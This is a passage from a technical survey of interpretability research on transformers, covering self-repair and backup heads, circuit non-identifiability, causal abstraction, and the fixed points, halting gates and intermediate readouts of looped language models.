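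In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer often removes part of what the previous layer wrote. This contradicts an assumption behind both problems, that later layers keep or strengthen what earlier layers wrote. They compared the directions of what each layer added to the stream for about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or mutually reinforcing content. The correction between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network.

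If two layers' additions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This cosine is an average, and in Llama 3.1 8B the second layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's response changed roughly in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer writing several candidate features and the next removing those that don't suit the context. Corrections were more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. A line break had about 12 corrections on average, compared with fewer than 8 for the word "sustainability". This fits the interpretation but doesn't prove it, since nobody has yet identified most of the removed candidates.

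The finding means that, in a dictionary trained on one layer, some features last for only one step and others exist only to cancel something the previous layer wrote. A probe may detect a short-lived feature accurately even though the feature has little effect on the answer. These features may also partly explain why descriptions of autoencoder features are often unspecific, as Patrawala and colleagues suggest. Reading two neighbouring layers together would help to separate features that persist from those the network cancels.

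### The number of paths

Residual connections let information skip any sub-block, so each sub-block doubles the number of routes through the network. If two sub-blocks f₁ and f₂ were linear, their output would be x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)), which has one term for each of the four routes. A network with n sub-blocks has 2ⁿ routes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of two sub-blocks each, which gives 2²⁴ routes, or about 16.8 million. If its 12 attention heads per layer are counted separately, each layer has 13 options for attention (one per head, plus skipping it) and 2 for the MLP. That makes 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion routes.

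Most of these paths may carry very little. If each sub-block passes on a tenth of the strength of its input, a path through k sub-blocks has strength 1/10ᵏ, and there are C(24, k) such paths, one for each way to choose k of the 24 sub-blocks. The 12,951 paths that pass through at most four sub-blocks then account for 94 percent of the total strength, though they make up less than 0.1 percent of all paths. If each sub-block passes on half instead, the same paths account for only 6 percent. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the sub-blocks pass on to know whether the short paths are enough.

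There is some evidence for short paths. A 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, cited in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), found that most of the effective paths in residual networks that classify images were short and that layers often did not depend on one another. The weak dependence between late layers that Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B is consistent with these findings.

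But a long path that has little effect on average over many inputs may still decide a particular answer. The indirect-object circuit, for example, depends on three groups of heads working in sequence. Because layers are nonlinear, f₂(x + f₁(x)) is generally not f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)), so the effect of one path depends on what arrives by the others. Before ignoring a set of paths, researchers therefore have to block them together on the task they are studying and check that the output stays the same.

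### Self-repair

Ablation removes a component by replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on another prompt. The resulting drop in performance understates the component's importance when later components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the total effect of ablating it with its direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. At most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

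Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At that rate, ablation would make a layer that directly contributed 1.0 seem to contribute only 0.3.

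Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction factor would work. Sometimes the model's prediction even improved after the ablation.

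Part of the repair came from normalization. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The final normalization divides by a number proportional to the stream's length, so it now divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

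If the original score is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it exceeded 1 on 91 percent of the examined tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

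The term "self-repair" suggests that components switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition was there all along. They asked four models, each from a different family, whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the signal in steps. A dose λ of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later neuron or direction r contributed to the verdict:

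E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the intact model, r contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the verdict. At λ = 0, it contributes +1. An ordinary ablation would make r look like a backup that had just become active, although r follows the same rule in both cases.

Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. A component that stayed inactive until some threshold would not produce a straight line. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

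Their result probably doesn't explain all self-repair. They chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. They also tested the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the rule. The rule doesn't explain the other three heads or much of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

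In the same circuit, backup heads hide most of the damage from removing the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing the three main name movers together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Someone who tested the heads separately would underestimate the importance of both groups.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. For example, a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7. The method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the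 result depended on which heads they removed.

Measurements on the intact model can be insufficient in principle. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. Counterweights are easier to detect because they already oppose the answer in an intact run, but researchers still have to change the signal to confirm what the counterweights do. In either case, a circuit that explains the intact model can give wrong predictions about what the model will do after someone disables part of it.

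### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even complete measurements may fit more than one explanation. "Either a or b, but not both" can be computed as (a or b) and not (a and b), or as (a and not b) or (b and not a). The two methods have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. A trained network may contain parts of both. If it contains two redundant branches, each branch alone is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

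Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm did not help, because several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

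Feature dictionaries have a related problem. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical results showing that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that generated them. In one analysis, the best autoencoder recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. If two circuits predict the same effects for every intervention researchers care about, they can use either one. If the circuits' predictions differ for a weight edit or an unusual input, researchers can test those predictions with an experiment. Claiming to have found *the* algorithm requires more evidence than claiming to have found one that predicts well.

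### When causal abstraction becomes trivial

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. A researcher chooses a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, patches the part of the state that supposedly holds one variable, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows the same logic.

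The test is informative only if the map is simple. If every input gives a different state at some layer, an arbitrarily complicated map can compute the original input from the state, run the proposed algorithm, and select a replacement state that makes the network output the required answer. With such a map, almost any algorithm will pass the test, as long as the network has states that make it output the required answers.

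Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result, under stated assumptions, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They also aligned language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The alignment reached 100 percent accuracy on the swaps, even though such models can't do the task. Probes that memorize their labels have the same weakness.

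Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result but can exclude true explanations. For example, accurately recovering both features stored in a single number requires a nonlinear map. Researchers reporting a causal-abstraction result should therefore state which maps they allowed. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control, because that network has learned nothing and any success comes from the map.

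### The cost of finding a circuit

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test. Finding the smallest circuit therefore requires a search that avoids testing every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard or harder. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve such a problem on every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

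Some of the problems remain hard even when the network has limited depth or an approximate answer is enough. Others are tractable, especially when researchers look for a circuit that works but doesn't have to be the smallest possible.

These worst-case results show that hard networks exist, usually by building a difficult logic problem into the weights, but trained networks may be much easier. Standard software solves large practical instances of many NP-hard problems in scheduling and circuit design. ACDC did not try every subset, yet it recovered most of the structure that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. The search for backup heads by Gong and colleagues needs only 284 evaluations for 141 candidate heads because the main heads are given.

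Whether trained networks are generally easy in this sense is an open question. Researchers rarely know the smallest circuit in a language model, so they can't tell how far a search's result is from it. Self-repair makes step-by-step searches especially unreliable. If two components can replace each other, removing either one alone seems harmless, so the search discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing all triples would take 487,344. Neither would be guaranteed to find a group of four heads that back each other up.

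### What comes from width, depth and training

Superposition appears even in toy models with a single hidden layer, so it does not require depth. It depends on width because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, but training determines which features share directions and how. In the experiments on compressed computation, training produced different solutions when only the penalty for errors changed.

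Some neurons can respond to several features even when a network is wide enough to give each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happened because the random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron and training kept them there. Such neurons make the network harder to interpret even where the feature directions don't overlap.

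Depth and residual connections determine the number of paths through a network, so training changes only the strength of each path. Depth also lets a network repeat features, build them gradually or compensate for missing ones, but doesn't force it to.

The corrections between neighbouring layers, for instance, develop during training. Patrawala and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo 7B and found no consistent pattern when training was 5 percent complete. Corrections had appeared by 21 percent and then grew stronger. They were missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, perhaps because those models use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. GPT-2 small does have backup heads, so backup behaviour can arise without this kind of correction.

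The researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that dropout had produced them, since it trains a network to tolerate missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this kind of repair. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors networks that can work without them, though they haven't tested this. Normalization provides another form of repair, which doesn't require later layers.

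Looping a network increases the number of paths through it without adding weights or widening its state. For example, running Ouro-2.6B four times instead of once raises the number of paths from 2⁹⁶ to 2³⁸⁴.

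## How a looped network settles, drifts or stops

Nobody can trace 2³⁸⁴ paths one by one. But every pass through a loop applies the same function, so researchers can treat the network as a dynamical system (a rule that turns each state into the next) and study where repeating the rule leads. If the state settles, explaining one late pass also explains the passes after it. Otherwise, each pass may need its own explanation.

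### Fixed points in classic recurrent networks

This approach predates looped transformers. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, applied it to recurrent networks that process signals over time. In these networks the state x moves at a velocity F(x), and a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. To find fixed points, they started from many states the network had visited and minimized

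q(x) = ½ ‖F(x)‖²

which equals zero only at a fixed point. Letting the network run reveals only stable fixed points, which attract the states around them. Minimizing q also finds unstable fixed points, where small deviations grow in at least one direction, and slow points, where the state barely moves. In a looped transformer, the equivalent of F is the change over one pass, R(h, e) − h.

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, so a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) describes how a small deviation changes. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If a network updates in separate passes, a deviation along an eigenvector dies out when the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. If the eigenvalue is complex, the state also rotates. The networks in *Opening the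 Black Box* change continuously, so a deviation dies out when the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows when it is positive.

One network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Nobody had designed a mechanism for it to do this. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles, stable in every direction but one. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. For one switch between memories, strengthening the input pulse in small steps brought the state's path closer and closer to a saddle, until the state tipped over into the new memory.

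Fixed points can be informative even when the state stays far from them. A 200-unit network that generated sine waves at 51 frequencies had a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the eigenvalues there closely matched the wave's frequency. Mapping all the fixed points of a looped language model is impractical because the model has thousands of dimensions per token and can have different fixed points for every text. Researchers have mostly studied whether the state of these models settles at all.

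### When a linear loop settles

The simplest loop with an input is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e

where A carries the old state forward and B adds the input e. A fixed point x* satisfies x* = A x* + B e. Subtracting this from the update rule gives

x(t+1) − x* = A (x(t) − x*), and therefore x(t) − x* = Aᵗ (x(0) − x*)

The gap converges to zero from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius ρ(A), the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of A, is less than 1.

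If the state is a single number, A is just a factor. Suppose the input adds 1 on every pass and the state starts at 0:

| Factor | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 4 | Pass 8 | Pass 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.64 | 11.4 | 201 |

With a factor of 0.5, the gap to the fixed point at 2 halves on every pass. Starting from 10, the value moves through 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 toward the same point. With a factor of 1.1, there is a fixed point at −10, but the gap to it grows by 10 percent per pass. A factor of 1 is marginally stable, because deviations neither shrink nor grow. A constant input then accumulates from pass to pass.

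The example also shows why input injection is useful. Without it, the loop with a factor of 0.5 ends at 0 from any starting state, so the input doesn't affect the result. With injection, the loop ends at 2 for an input of 1 and at 4 for an input of 2. A nonlinear loop without injection can have several stable states, like the three-bit network, but the input can then only select one from a predetermined set. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) draws this contrast and shows that when a loop with injection has attracting fixed points, these vary smoothly with the input.

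A transformer's loop is not linear, so Prairie and colleagues separate its update into three parts:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R̄(h(t), e)

R̄ contains everything that attention and the MLPs contribute. Without injection, the residual connections pass the old state on unchanged, so A is the identity matrix. Its spectral radius is exactly 1, which makes the linear part only marginally stable. Some designs add e to the state, which leaves A as the identity. Huginn joins the two vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. A is then part of that matrix, so training can raise or lower its spectral radius. Blayney and colleagues prove that, with the usual random starting weights, this radius begins below 1 in very wide networks.

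A radius below 1 does not guarantee that the whole loop is stable. If the factor is 0.5 but the nonlinear part adds 0.7 times the state near the fixed point, the total is 1.2 and deviations grow. If the factor is 1 and the nonlinear part contributes −0.5 times the state, the total is 0.5 and the loop settles.

### Where four looped models end up

Blayney and colleagues looked for fixed points in Huginn, Ouro-1.4B, the 770-million-parameter Parcae and Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary Llama model of 1 billion parameters that other researchers had converted into a looped one. They ran 256 GSM8K problems and their solutions through each model and used the state after 128 passes as an approximate fixed point. For each layer l and pass r, they measured the distance

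‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

It fell quickly in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae. Ouro kept drifting and did not reach a fixed point.

A settled state can still change within a pass. If a pass returns the state it received, each layer in the block receives the same input on the next pass and produces the same output. These outputs usually differ from layer to layer, so the state repeats a cycle. For example, if a block's first layer adds 3 and its second layer halves the result, a state of 3 becomes 6 and then 3 again on every pass. Someone who reads the state only at the end of each pass will see a constant 3 and miss the change to 6.

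Attention settles as the state settles. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes between passes by at most a constant times the change in the state the layer reads. Over the first eight passes, each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, whose layers changed their behaviour on later passes.

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, the researchers also ran 12-layer loops with random weights. Every version without input injection was unstable. Most versions with injection settled, but those with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps did not. One unstable design combined pre-normalization with no injection, which made the state grow without limit while its direction barely changed. It therefore looked stable on a common measure, the cosine similarity between passes.

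After training, the spectral radius of A was 0.24 in Huginn and 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in the retrofitted versions of TinyLlama, Llama and OLMo-2, all below 1. But Blayney and colleagues caution that the linear analysis does not cover Huginn or Ouro. Both normalize the residual stream itself, so A alone does not describe how the old state carries over, and the figure of 0.24 can't explain why Huginn settles.

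A few tokens never settle, even in a stable model. Geiping and colleagues saw some states in Huginn circle and others drift steadily in one direction. In the later tests, about 0.02 percent of GSM8K tokens behaved this way. The share rose to 0.14 percent when the researchers put a long description of the assistant's character before the problem, and 2.8 percent of problems then had at least one such token. These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

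Shrinking steps do not prove that a state is settling either. Ouro's steps become small too, yet its state drifts. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the same direction cover a total distance of 2.1 after 4 passes and 5.4 after 128, and that total keeps growing without limit.

How far the state moves depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size. Four steps of length 1 end at a distance of 4 from the start if they all point the same way, but only 2 if they are all at right angles to one another. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) studied models with several separate loops, each repeating only one or two layers. It found small refinements inside each loop and a larger drift from one loop to the next. As training progressed, the steps inside a loop became smaller and closer to perpendicular. Such a loop seems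 to adjust different details on each pass instead of pushing the state one way.

### The same stages on every pass

An ordinary transformer goes through its stages once, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and found that most of the looped models repeat a similar sequence of stages on every pass. They combined each pass with any layers before and after the loop, then compared the resulting attention profile with that of an ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro.

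Retrofitted Llama inherited its stages from the original Llama, but Ouro and Parcae developed theirs while training as looped models. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers, made by copying a stack of 24. Each half goes through every stage, so the model runs through the full sequence of stages eight times in four passes.

Huginn was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. It normalizes the stream after every attention and MLP step, which keeps the first token's state from becoming enormous. This prevents the attention sinks that mark the middle stage in other models. An experiment on retrofitted Llama gives this explanation some support: zeroing the output of one MLP removed the model's enormous states, and its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model.

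This repetition makes looped models easier to explain, because stable attention patterns suggest that a layer often keeps the same role across passes. But the layer may handle different content each time, so researchers still have to examine the states.

### Running more passes than in training

At a fixed point, another pass returns the same state, so a network that has settled by pass 32 gives the same output after pass 64. Further passes are then predictable but useless. Blayney and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this stability helps or restricts reasoning.

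Models that drift are less predictable. Ouro's stages shifted away from their trained pattern when it ran for more than four passes, and Zhu and colleagues had already found that its performance drops there. Huginn's performance stays level or improves beyond its usual depth.

Many other differences between Ouro and Huginn could explain this, so Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models that differed only in the matrix A, which they replaced with a single number between 0.25 and 1. The number of passes varied during training, averaging 8 and never exceeding 16. With A at 0.25, the stages and prediction quality held up as the number of passes increased to 128. At 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse outside the trained range.

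Growth alone does not explain such failures. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) modified the released Ouro models, which normalize their state at the end of every pass. They kept this step on the last pass, where it prepares the state for the output layer, and removed it from the others.

The test questions were logic circuits with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. With four passes, Ouro-2.6B's accuracy fell from 64 percent to zero, although the state never grew to much more than twice its one-pass length. The model scored below chance because it no longer produced either permitted answer. Its output probabilities first spread over nearly the whole vocabulary, and by 32 passes it usually gave the same wrong token.

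Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the loop at run time must match the loop used in training, because the last layers have adapted to the states that loop produces. They tested this by damaging models of 19 million parameters in the same way. Retraining the output layer and its normalization recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. Retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it on the circuit task.

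Models trained without the normalization step from the start did better than those trained with it. Both kinds trained with four passes, and the table gives their average accuracy on logic circuits over 16 training runs:

| Passes at run time | With normalization between passes (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 94.8 |
| 4 (as in training) | 96.3 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 99.7 |
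| 16 | 61.8 | 98.1 |
| 32 | 58.4 | 93.2 |

The models with normalization lost accuracy at depths above and below the trained depth, even though each ran the same loop it had trained with. Using the same loop is therefore necessary but not sufficient to preserve accuracy at other depths. In the other models, the state grew to almost five times its initial length with little loss of accuracy. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the loop settles because each addition becomes smaller relative to the growing state, but they did not measure the size of the steps.

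This is hard to reconcile with the Parcae-style models, whose predictions worsened as their states grew. The two experiments used different tasks and architectures, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* also reports a benefit from a form of normalization in the loop. Its best model with this step beat its best model without it by 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Whether to normalize between passes is therefore an open question, but removing normalization from a model trained with it is clearly risky.

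### Constraining the update and fixing the loop count

Developers can build stability into the loop instead of hoping that training finds it. In models where training could choose A freely, Prairie and colleagues found that runs which diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while runs which converged stayed below 1. Parcae rules out the first case by construction. Its A is a diagonal matrix, so each coordinate of the state has its own factor:

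a_i = exp(−Δ_i · exp(w_i))

Here w_i is a learned number and Δ_i is a learned positive step size. Since exp(w_i) is positive, the exponent is negative and a_i lies between 0 and 1. For example, a_i is about 0.61 when w_i = 0 and Δ_i = 0.5. Training can change how quickly a coordinate's old value decays, but it cannot make the linear part amplify that value.

The constraint makes training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. Parcae converged at all five rates tested, while a version with a normalized stream converged only at the lowest two and the unconstrained design only at the lowest. Parcae still needed two other changes. Normalizing the injected input prevented sudden jumps in the training error late in long runs. Varying the number of passes within each small batch of training text made the model usable with few passes. In a 140-million-parameter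 model, this cut the error after one pass from 8.99 to 3.38 and hardly changed the error after eight.

The simplest way to control how long a loop runs is to fix the number of passes. Every token then takes the same amount of computation, which limits how much the model can compute before the next token. But the number has to suit the model. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained with two passes, and *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that with only one, its text became degenerate and its scores fell to zero.

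Adding passes has limits even in a stable model. Parcae's error after T passes follows

L(T) = L_∞ + Z exp(−zT)

where L_∞ is the error that remains however long the loop runs, and Z and z are fitted constants. The gains level off near the average number of passes used in training. A model trained with more passes can reach a lower error but approaches it more slowly, so training for greater depth also raises the number of passes needed at run time.

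Differences in training depth affect comparisons between models run for the same number of passes. Thirty-two passes are eight times the training depth of a model that trained with four, but 32 times that of a model that trained with one. Viakhirev and colleagues found that a looped model seemed far better than an ordinary stack of 24 layers when both ran for 32 passes. On logic circuits, they could no longer detect a difference when each model ran for eight times its own training depth, though with only six training runs per design, they could have missed a moderate one.

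### Halting gates and early exit

A fixed count spends as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. Halting gates, such as Ouro's exit gate, are meant to avoid this. If e_t is the gate's probability of stopping after pass t, given that the model has not stopped already, the overall probability of stopping there is

q_t = e_t (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_{t−1})

and the last permitted pass gets whatever probability remains. Ouro adds up these probabilities and stops at the first pass where the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the gate of a four-pass model produces 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three passes. The stopping probabilities are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and their running sums 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 stops the loop after two passes, and one of 0.7 after three. Users can therefore trade accuracy for speed without retraining the model.

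Popescu and colleagues investigated why such gates often perform poorly. During training, the gate also determines how much each pass counts towards the error:

loss = Σ q_t ℓ_t + β KL(q ‖ π)

where ℓ_t is the error of the prediction after pass t. The second term penalizes stopping probabilities that differ from a preset distribution π. If the gate gives a pass little probability, that pass gets little training. A poor result could therefore come from a gate that picks the wrong pass or from passes that never learned to produce good answers.

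To tell these apart, the researchers trained small models on arithmetic with remainders, with expressions of up to 10 operations and at most six passes. Some models had a gate, while others gave each pass a fixed weight, the same for all inputs, so that training shaped the states without also teaching the model when to stop. In the most successful version, the weights for the six passes were about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. After training the fixed-weight models, the researchers added a simple rule that stopped the loop once the top answer's score was far enough ahead of the second.

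| Training | Stopping rule | Average passes for 95% accuracy | Average passes for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Lead of the top answer | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Gate with a hidden layer | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

The gates gave harder expressions more passes, but the intermediate answers were not good enough. One gated model reached only 76 percent accuracy even when it ran all six passes, compared with 100 percent for a model with fixed weights.

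Popescu and colleagues then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. New gates worked well on the states of a model with fixed weights, so gates could learn when to stop. On the states of a model trained jointly with a gate, new gates did no better than the original, so the problem was mainly in the states that joint training had produced.

The evidence from Ouro is weaker, since the researchers could change only its stopping rule. They compared the built-in gate with simple rules on six benchmarks for each of two model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons and used fewer passes in 7, but did both in only 3. Many differences were small and came from single runs. The gate has no clear advantage over these simple rules, which need no training. It is still useful, since on four benchmarks it made Ouro-1.4B an estimated 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast and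 lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

A loop that settles can waste passes if it stops only when its state has almost stopped changing. In the arithmetic model with fixed weights, this rule used 5.80 of the 6 passes on average, and checking it made the model slower than running all six. Stopping once the top answer had a large enough lead took 1.26 passes on average, with no loss of accuracy. The state evidently kept changing long after the answer was clear, perhaps in directions that hardly affect the output.

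Pappone and colleagues propose deciding when to stop by how much the step size changes from one pass to the next, rather than by the step size itself. They report that this was faster and more stable than stopping when the steps are small, and better than the rule Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn, which stops when the output probabilities barely change.

Rules based on confidence have a different weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. In the altered Ouro models, the top token's lead grew between 4 and 32 passes while accuracy stayed at zero, so a rule based on that lead could have accepted an answer that was not one of the options.

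## Reading the intermediate steps of looped and recursive models

A stopping rule uses only the model's prediction after each pass, but explaining the answer also requires knowing what each pass contributed. If a looped model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the number 6 should appear in its state before 7 does, and replacing the 6 should change the answer. Researchers have found such steps in small networks trained on tasks with known solutions. The evidence from language models is weaker and depends heavily on how researchers read the states.

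### Huginn's arithmetic through two lenses

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They tested it on 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" To keep the model from writing out its working, they told it to give only the answer and showed it four examples. Huginn ran 16 passes per token, which makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 virtual layers. It answered only 19 percent of the questions correctly.

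Lu and colleagues read the state after every virtual layer with the logit lens and with a second method, the coda lens. The coda lens runs the state through Huginn's two closing layers, C, before applying the output layer:

coda lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(C(norm(h))))

In normal use, these closing layers receive only states from the last of the block's four layers. The coda lens worked well on those states and poorly on most others. On one fourth-layer state, it returned "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2", while the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships". On a first-layer state, the logit lens returned mostly numbers, while the coda lens returned "answer" and "clarification". This pattern repeated on every pass, so a plot of either lens's output against depth jumps up and down instead of converging smoothly.

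To look for intermediate steps, the researchers picked 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used each lens only on the layer it read best and tracked how high each result ranked in the lens's list of words. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should reach the top first. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final result usually ranked higher. In most examples, the two switched order at around the sixth pass. This might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer, but the researchers did not test that.

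Extra passes also did little to replace written reasoning. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K problems directly, its accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 passes to 4.9 percent with 32, and didn't improve further with 256. When it wrote out its working, it scored 25 or 38 percent, depending on how strictly answers were matched. Lu and colleagues found limited evidence of a latent chain of thought in Huginn, though their tools might miss a subtler one. The low scores suggest that Huginn may instead do little multi-step arithmetic within its loop, which would leave few steps for any lens to find.

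### Fitting a lens to each loop

An unsuitable lens can hide meaningful content in a loop's states. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) first fitted lenses that measured how each state in Ouro-2.6B affected the state at the end of the last loop. For the first three loops, the readout was mostly punctuation. When they instead measured each state's effect on the end of the same loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. The effect on the end of the last loop had varied so much between prompts that averaging cancelled most of it.

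For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the readout in the first loop included "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed through the fourth. The prompt does not mention Italy, so this is an intermediate step a person would recognize. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. For an easier question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first loop.

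Ouro's representation of such a concept changes within each loop. The model is trained to make a prediction after every loop, so the state becomes readable to the output layer at the end of each one, and the next loop converts it back. "Italy" was present in the middle of both the second and third loops, but none of the linear maps Wang and Reid fitted could carry it from one to the other.

Later loops can also undo a change made in an earlier one. When the researchers swapped an intermediate concept for another in loops 2, 3 and 4, the answer changed to match in 38 percent of trials, but swapping it in loop 2 alone worked in only 21 percent. In the failed trials with loop 2 alone, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of that loop to 44 by the end of the fourth, and the original answer was back in first place. The loops seem to recompute parts of the answer from the prompt,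 so a step that appears in one loop may not be the only source of the final answer.

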